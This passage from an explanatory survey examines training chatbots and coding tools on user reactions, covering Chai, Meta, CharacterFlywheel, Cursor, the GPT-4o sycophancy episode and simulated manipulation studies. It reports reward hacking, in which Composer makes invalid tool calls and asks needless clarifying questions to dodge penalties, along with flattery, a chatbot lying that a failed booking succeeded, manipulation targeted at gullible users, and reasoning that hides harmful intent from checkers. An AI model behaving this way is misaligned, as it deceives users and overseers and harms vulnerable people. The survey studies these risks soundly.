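Once the weight has settled, a constraint is mathematically equivalent to a weighted sum with the right weights, just as a limit on KL divergence is equivalent to a KL penalty. But a constraint's weight adapts as the policy changes, and the developer doesn't have to guess how many likes a unit of helpfulness is worth. This is a good reason to prefer a constraint for qualities that a product must not lose, such as accuracy.

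A constraint is only as reliable as its measurements. If the helpfulness model also overrates flattery, the policy can meet the limit while its advice gets worse. Small gains elsewhere can also offset a large loss on medical questions in the average score, so important categories need their own limits.

### Defences that need fresh human judgment

KL penalties, ensembles, BNRM and constraints can all work with the labels a developer already has, so they can't reveal that flattery is a mistake if those labels reward it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with human judgments not used in training, as well as adversarial prompts and safety tests.

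New human judgments can show when to stop training. If people compare 1,000 responses from each saved version of the policy with responses from the starting model, the margin of error on each win rate is about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a serious decline in quality, but not to find exactly when quality peaked.

They can also help a developer choose a reward model before training anything. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose generating many responses with the starting model and scoring them with the candidate reward model and a trusted judge. An average of the trusted scores, with weights proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the candidate's score, estimates the quality that the best policy would reach. The estimate becomes unstable when $\beta$ is small, and it can miss a stock phrase that the starting model almost never uses.

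Finally, a developer can collect new labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate the benefit by dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, the final true score is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(a-b\log\frac dk\Big) = d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k.$$

With $d=5$ and $b=0.1$, four rounds add about 0.7 to the true score. The researchers didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail for very short rounds. Retraining corrects errors that arise because the policy's responses no longer resemble the old training data. But if the new labels are likes from users who prefer flattery, the extra rounds only make the policy more flattering, so the new labels have to come from people who check the advice.

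## What happened when chat products trained on their users' reactions?

Companies that trained chatbots on users' reactions got more of those reactions, and some also got longer conversations or more returning users. The training also produced unwanted habits, such as a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. Chai and Meta randomly assigned users to different models, so their tests are good evidence that the models changed users' behavior. Neither company reported whether users were better off.

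### Chai's companion chatbots

The earliest of these large tests took place on Chai's companion app in 2023. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. They then used best-of-N sampling, generating four candidate replies and using the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model, a version of GPT-2 with as few as 124 million parameters, predicted the labels described earlier, such as whether the user would continue the conversation.

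The team compared users with and without the reward model, mainly by the average number of messages a user sent per session. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in its size added only 5. With 12 million labelled responses, conversations were 51% longer.

The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 70%, which doesn't match any single experiment in the text. It may combine the 51% with a separate finding that choosing from 16 replies instead of four made conversations another 13.6% longer, since $1.51\times1.136\approx1.71$. The paper is a preprint that still has some placeholder numbers, so the 70% is less reliable than the individual results.

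To measure retention, the team gave separate groups of new users one of three reward models, or none, for thirty days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The well-known 30% retention gain therefore came from the combined label. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which is too wide to show that the combined label beat the regeneration label. But the continuation label did the most for conversation length and the least for retention. Perhaps people come back to a chatbot that rarely irritates them, even if their sessions don't get longer.

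All these changes are relative, and the paper doesn't give the underlying retention rates. If 10% of users normally returned on day 30, a 30% increase would bring that to 13%.

Irvine and colleagues also tried predicting star ratings. Reward models trained to predict whether a reply would get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, but one trained to predict the full four stars had no clear effect. Avoiding bad replies apparently mattered more than finding the best ones.

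In one of their side experiments, an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds shortened them by 6%. Engagement can therefore change even when the content of the replies doesn't, and a developer who replaces a slow model with a faster one could mistake the effect of speed for better answers.

### Meta's heart reactions

At Meta, Han and colleagues went further than Chai and trained the language model itself to earn hearts. They first checked whether their reward model could predict live results. It scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on their responses to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in Meta's live tests of those versions.

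With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. The reward model was clearly useful for predicting hearts, but Meta hadn't trained any of the ten versions to earn them, so the correlation couldn't show how accurate the predictions would remain once a policy started to exploit the reward model's errors.

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three put the same weights on helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

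| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million prompts instead of 1,000. The reward model's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. The live gains were both smaller than these increases, though the differences are within the margin of error.

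That margin is probably too narrow, because the significance test treats every prompt as independent. Someone who likes sending hearts may send several, so a few enthusiastic users in one group can shift its total. If each user sends $m$ prompts and the reactions of a single user have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

The aggressive version's 28% increase is almost certainly real, since it would stay significant until the variance was about nine times as large. The moderate version's 9.7% increase is less certain. Its p-value is 0.034, and it would lose significance at the 5% level if the variance were 17% larger. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of 0.02 within each user's data would raise the variance by that much.

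Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because reward scores have no fixed zero point. The differences between scores are more informative. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is 52%. But these scores come from a reward model for helpfulness, and the team had trained all three versions to score well on helpfulness too. People who judged the responses directly might have found a larger loss.

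Most of the visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The team found that the heart model distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers, and considered it useful mainly for improving tone and style.

### How the chatbot learned to say "bye"

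The goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. People often add a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The end of a pleasant conversation led to both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model learned only that the two go together, so it scored farewells higher wherever they appeared.

Training then made farewells more common in conversations that weren't ending. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a chat, and the high-scoring response said it had been nice to talk and wished the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, since questions prompt users to keep talking.

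Selection can spread such a habit quickly. The team trained on the best of four responses. If 0.72% of responses contain "bye" and the four are independent, at least one of them contains it 2.8% of the time, so a reward model that always scored farewells highest could raise their share to 2.8% in one round. The actual training ran for about 10,000 steps, but it also included a KL penalty and other rewards that favoured ordinary answers.

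The word "bye" explains little of the increase in hearts, so banning it would have removed the most obvious sign of the problem but left most of the change in place. If responses with "bye" are still twice as likely as usual to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% increases total hearts by only about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. The rest probably came from the warmer tone and from farewells that don't use the word.

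Han and colleagues limited the habit by giving hearts a lower weight. This stopped the repeated goodbyes, but "bye" was still almost three times as common in the moderate version as in the baseline. For future work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, a constraint of the kind described in the previous section.

### CharacterFlywheel

Meta's other team, Nie and colleagues, made annotators' preferences the main reward. Between January 2024 and April 2025 they developed 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight of these came after the public launch in July 2024.

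For each version, the team sampled recent conversations, asked annotators which of two responses was more engaging, and trained reward models on their choices. They used the reward models first to pick good responses for fine-tuning and then in reinforcement learning. Finally, they compared the new version with the current one in a seven-day live test, usually giving each 10% of traffic.

The team had to repeat this cycle because their reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from the latest batch of that data, but on 57.2% of those from October. For conversations that annotators held with the characters, agreement dropped from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. Fresh prompts also helped the policy. In a live test, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced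 10.6% more engagement depth than the same training on older prompts.

Nie and colleagues use two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in the test period on which a user is active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who are active at all. Depth can rise when a product gets worse, because it leaves out people who stop using the product. Suppose half of the users send ten messages a week and the other half send two. If all the light users leave, depth rises from six to ten, although the total number of messages has fallen.

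The table shows the results for the eight versions after launch. The win rate is how often a reward model preferred the new version's response to the previous version's, on prompts from either ordinary users or internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
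| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The paper reports that seven of eight versions improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both, and only four had statistically significant gains on both. The margins of error are more reliable than those in the heart study because the team calculated them from each user's total activity, which accounts for repeated behaviour by the same person.

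Some of the gains had little to do with learning from preferences. Version 9 let users ask a character for images, and the team credits this feature with the version's entire gain, a 1.7% increase in breadth. In version 10 the characters began to send images unprompted, and the team calls this the main reason for that version's increase.

The focus on social chat also made the model worse at mathematics and programming. The last version before launch scored 50.5% on a test of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary Llama model of the same size, and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 86.0%. But the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, which may matter more to someone who wants to chat with a fictional character.

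### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

Version 12 looked like the best model yet by the reward model's scores, beating its predecessor on 70.7% of users' prompts. In the live test, however, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. On internal prompts, version 12 outscored its predecessor only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model on the kind of prompts used to train it.

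One response was a rule of thumb that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between users' prompts and internal prompts is a warning. The reasoning is the same as for a KL budget.

The evidence for a 65% limit is weak because it rests on one failure. Version 11, one of the most successful versions, had already exceeded it at 66.5%. The paper says that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but its results table lists version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, at 68.1%. Elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 70%.

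The gap between the two win rates separates version 12 from the others more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for the rest. A real improvement should usually show up on both sets of prompts, so the gap is also the more plausible warning sign. But one failure isn't enough to set a threshold for either measure.

It is also unclear exactly what was wrong with version 12. The paper lists heavy use of emoji among its faults, but in the detailed results, 16.7% of version 12's responses contained emoji, compared with 15.9% for version 11 and 22.7% for version 8.

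A separate experiment shows that such habits don't always come from the reward model. The team removed all emoji from responses before scoring, so that the reward model couldn't favour responses that used them. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team began cleaning up the training prompts too.

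The team said they kept predicted user reactions out of reinforcement learning because version 12 had failed and because the four biases described earlier made these predictions easy to exploit. Instead, they used predicted continuation and predicted thumbs up as additional scores for ranking responses in rejection sampling.

Ranking is safer than reinforcement learning because it can choose only among responses that a model already writes, but it doesn't fully prevent drift. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions also learned from the best of four responses, and its goodbyes still became more common over many rounds. CharacterFlywheel rebuilds its fine-tuning data only once per version and relies more on annotators' preferences than on user signals, which should slow drift. Nie and colleagues don't report how much the user signals added to the results.

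### Coding tools that learn from accepted suggestions

AI code editors suggest the next few words or lines as a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion. This gives the editor's developers a far denser signal than likes, because every suggestion shown is either accepted or not. Cursor, a company that makes such an editor, handles more than 400 million requests for suggestions a day.

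Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains on these decisions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. The company releases a new version and collects data on it within about two hours, so that each training step uses reactions to the current model.

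The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer unwanted interruptions, which is valuable but different from giving programmers more useful code.

GitHub reports a similar pattern for a tool that suggests edits to existing code. Its November release had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate but showed 24.5% fewer suggestions, which implies about 4.5% fewer accepted edits. GitHub trained this tool against a language model that grades suggestions, and used acceptance only to decide which versions to release. Cognition, which makes a similar tool, warns in *Windsurf Tab v2* that a company can inflate its acceptance rate by suggesting edits less often. Cognition kept its own rate constant and increased the amount of code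 per prediction by an average of 54%. Some users called a model too aggressive while others called the same model too timid, so Cognition added a setting that lets each user choose how aggressive it is.

The acceptance rate is also a weak signal because short, obvious suggestions are the easiest to accept. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of simple suggestions. The company now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. During reinforcement learning, an early version of the new model padded its suggestions with comments until the team penalised this.

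Programmers also often accept a suggestion first and check it later, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, a 2026 paper on the JetBrains editors. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to follow longer pauses since the last one. A model trained on acceptance may therefore learn when to offer suggestions as well as what to write.

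*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the code programmers end up with, rather than on whether they press the accept button. The system, at Tencent, records the code on either side of the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. Once the programmer moves to another part of the file, it treats whatever is now between those two pieces of code as the right answer. A language model trims this to the length of a normal suggestion, and further checks remove errors and passwords. The team fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion parameters on 50,000 of these examples. Each example contains a correction, which a rejected suggestion alone doesn't provide.

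Acceptance rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes to the product may have contributed. The share of code that came from the AI rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick compromise. The model may also train on its own mistakes, because a subtly wrong suggestion that nobody corrects becomes a training target.

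Cursor has extended its approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported in March 2026 that the company released a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster. Chai's artificial delays showed that speed alone can change how people behave, so faster responses may explain part of the improvement.

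Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. The model therefore learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until the team noticed and changed the reward.

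Meta's user signals had the opposite effect and discouraged clarifying questions. They left out the value of good questions, while Cursor's reward left out the drawbacks of unnecessary ones.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when a model is trained on real users, because people who need working code are unforgiving. But users' reactions hadn't stopped the unnecessary questions, which the team caught by monitoring how often the agent edited code.

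### What engagement gains show about benefit

People use companion chatbots mostly by choice and for fun, so a user who keeps coming back probably enjoys them. Chai's retention gain is therefore better evidence of benefit than longer conversations would be. Different reward models scored best on the two measures in Chai's test, so the measures can't both reliably show what is best for users. Retention is also imperfect evidence, because people can return out of habit or dependence.

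Engagement can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the help. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that most people who had a choice picked a sycophantic chatbot over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood, not because the advice was better. Feeling understood may be valuable in itself, but a company that sees only increased use can't tell whether the advice helped. Meta's heart study fits this pattern, since hearts increased most in emotional conversations while the helpfulness score fell.

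Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Han and colleagues don't report retention for the three versions in the live test, so it's unclear whether a chatbot that earns more hearts also brings more people back. They suspect that the goodbyes could harm engagement in the long run. CharacterFlywheel's tests lasted only a week each, so some of the gains could reflect curiosity about a new version.

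Coding tools offer somewhat better evidence, because code has to work. If an edit is still there later, a programmer has at least found it good enough to keep, but it may contain a bug nobody has noticed or take longer to maintain than code the programmer would have written.

Measuring benefit directly would require combining methods that these studies used separately. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of harm in real conversations but could not show how the same users would have rated a different response. Chai and Meta had comparison groups but didn't measure harm. A company could randomly assign users to two versions, as Meta did, and have experts check a sample of the advice from each. To detect a fall in the share of sound advice from 80% to 78%, the experts would need to check about 6,500 answers per version, less than 1% of the prompts each version answered in Meta's heart study.

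## Does training on approval teach flattery and manipulation?

Training on approval can teach a model to flatter, because many people rate agreement highly even when it is unwarranted. In simulations, it has also taught models to lie and to manipulate the most susceptible users. It is harder to say how much of the flattery in real chatbots comes from users' approval, because pretraining, annotators' preferences and other rewards can also contribute.

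### From agreement to reward

If most users prefer an answer that confirms their mistaken belief to one that corrects it, a reward model that fits their votes perfectly will score the confirming answer higher. No correction for randomly flipped votes can remove this preference.

A reward model can learn to favour agreement even from labels without errors. Suppose users are right 90% of the time and every label favours the accurate answer. The answer that agrees with the user then wins 90% of comparisons. A reward model that can detect agreement but not accuracy scores agreement $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$ higher, including when the user is wrong. A reward model that can identify the accurate answer can avoid this mistake, so the risk is greatest on questions where it does so least reliably.

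### Evidence from preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time when users questioned its answers.

To see whether human preferences could explain this, the team analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the annotators' choices. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but annotators also favoured truthful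 responses.

Optimising against the reward model for Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's comments on users' work became more biased towards what the user liked, and it repeated more of their mistakes. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training had probably contributed.

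Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, argue that the usual explanation is too simple, because agreement is a fault only when the user's claim doesn't deserve it. They used a language model to judge users' claims and how much each response agreed with those claims. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user minus the share in which it agreed less. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors who compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment collects judgments from annotators in five countries.

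| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and in two of the datasets it is even weaker or reversed when users make invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Chatbot Arena, the exception, most resembles training on likes because people there judge answers to their own questions. The preference for agreement there rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. But the datasets contain different prompts and responses, so the difference between them doesn't prove that users are more easily flattered than annotators.

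A weak preference in the labels can have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.35. If agreeableness alone raised a reward model's score by this much, a policy that began by giving both kinds of response equally often would end up giving the more agreeable one 97% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives 73%. Both results are hypothetical, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the three datasets and other qualities also affect the scores.

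### How people rate flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports experiments on how flattery affects the people who receive it. The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

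In the most realistic of three experiments with people, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version endorsed what the participant had done, and the other disapproved. Participants who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again.

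A difference of 0.46 points is modest. The confidence interval suggests that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If so, and if the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a participant given the endorsing chatbot would give a higher rating than a participant given the disapproving one about 59% of the time. That is about the same as the figure calculated above for HH-RLHF, and optimisation could magnify the difference in the same way.

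The experiment had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery, though a reward model would learn to avoid criticism either way. Participants were all in the United States and reported what they intended to do, not what they later did. In a separate experiment, switching between a warm and a neutral tone didn't significantly change the effect on people's judgment, so removing compliments and exclamation marks probably wouldn't solve the problem if the advice still took the user's side.

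### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

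The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the several rewards OpenAI already used. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that these users were also more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour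 was slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test compared votes, choices between two answers and patterns of use. A model trained partly on votes should do well on votes, so favourable results were weak evidence that its answers had improved. The testers' doubts were the more independent evidence, but they were hard to quantify.

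OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

OpenAI didn't establish that the new reward caused the flattery. It called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To separate the effects of just three changes and their interactions, a developer would have to train and compare eight versions, one for each combination. OpenAI's accounts of the episode don't include such a comparison.

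Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more definite explanation: the company had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the version it restored was also sycophantic, so the April reward can't be the whole cause. User feedback in general could still be the whole cause, because OpenAI had used it in other forms before.

### What OpenAI has said about feedback since

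OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how, and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, and the sycophantic update had done well on that measure.

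GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model that month and was less validating, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some users found it cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Tangermann, citing the Wall Street Journal in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, reports that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a December 2025 memo. It is unclear from the phrase whether he meant training on votes or only studying them. According to excerpts from the Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. The Journal also reported that early versions trained heavily on these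 choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the choices for later updates because the model was popular, although some employees had warned that relying on them too much could make it unsafe.

These accounts suggest that OpenAI changed how it weighed user feedback during 2025 but didn't give it up.

### Manipulation in simulated conversations

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a chatbot on users' ratings could teach it worse ways to win approval than flattery. They chose four settings where they expected this to happen, and used language models to play the users and rate the chatbot.

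| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after the user took the risk | To leave out the dangers |
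| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training and at first rarely behaved badly in most of these settings. In each round, the team collected conversations with the current model, labelled the highest-rated ones as good and the lowest-rated ones as bad, and trained the model on these labels with KTO. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The team found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

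The team thought it unrealistic that every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement to take drugs, so they made only some users "gameable", with background descriptions that implied they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The rest seemed independent and gave harmful encouragement low ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

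Being rare doesn't protect these users, because the formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately and has no term for how common that prompt is. If the prompt reveals that a user is easily led, the best response doesn't depend on what other users would think of it. Without such a clue, the model would have to treat everyone alike. If manipulation then raised the ratings of 2% of users by one point and lowered those of the other 98% by one point, the average would fall by 0.96, and training would discourage it.

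Targeted behaviour is also hard to find. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations resemble therapy, 2% of those involve vulnerable users, and the model manipulates those users 90% of the time. About one conversation in 5,600 would be harmful, and a random sample of 1,000 would have an 84% chance of containing none. In the experiments, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

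Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix examples from safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little, while scores on the standard tests improved. A developer relying on those tests might have believed the problem was solved.

They then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage the user from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

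The researchers also had a model trained in the therapy setting write out private reasoning before it answered. In this reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A developer checking the reasoning for bad intentions could therefore be misled, although such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

### How far simulated users support the claim

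The experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate users through ordinary training if some users reward manipulation and the model can recognise them, but not how many real users would reward it. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what simulated users liked, and they acknowledge that the setting with risky actions is unrealistic. They didn't test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

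Real feedback is also much rarer. A simulator can rate every conversation, but the developers at Google in the earlier study rated only 0.6% of responses. If 2% of a million therapy-like conversations were with vulnerable users, those 20,000 conversations would produce only about 120 ratings at that rate. The model might take longer to learn to target these users, or might not learn to at all. But dependent users may talk more and give more ratings than others, and a large product can collect ratings for months.

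Other evidence makes parts of the simulation more plausible. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary people gave higher ratings to advice that took their side. Chatbots with memory can also store a great deal of information about their users. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short description of a simulated user before that user's message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person made little difference. This shows that the models already adjust their agreement to fit the person, but not that they learned from ratings to target users.

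Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. Those evaluators were real people, but the stakes were lower. The evidence supports treating manipulation as a realistic risk of training on approval, but it doesn't show that manipulation has happened in a commercial chatbot.

### What user feedback is good for

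Giving up user feedback would remove the incentive to flatter users, but annotators have biases too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the paid workers who labelled HH-RLHF had a slightly stronger overall preference for agreement than Chatbot Arena's visitors. Annotators also can't know whether a suggested computer repair or recipe worked for the user.

OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Users' complaints also drew attention, within two days of the April update's release, to a problem that the automated tests and A/B tests had missed.

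Investigating complaints is safer than using them as a reward signal. In the booking simulation, users responded badly when the chatbot admitted that a booking had failed. They were right that something had gone wrong, but training on their ratings taught the chatbot to hide the failure. A person reviewing the complaints could have found and repaired the faulty booking tool.

### Third-party judgments

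Another option is to have someone other than the user judge the answer. The newsletter Interconnects argues that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the response. A third party has less reason to enjoy praise meant for the user. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person.

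Outsiders can still mistake a persuasive falsehood for the truth. Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception, and paired a helpful correction with a convincing answer that agreed with the user. Five crowdworkers who didn't hold the misconception judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model gave the false answer the higher score almost half the time. The team made the test difficult on purpose by picking the most convincing of 4,096 false answers. The results suggest that third parties need time and sources to check the facts.

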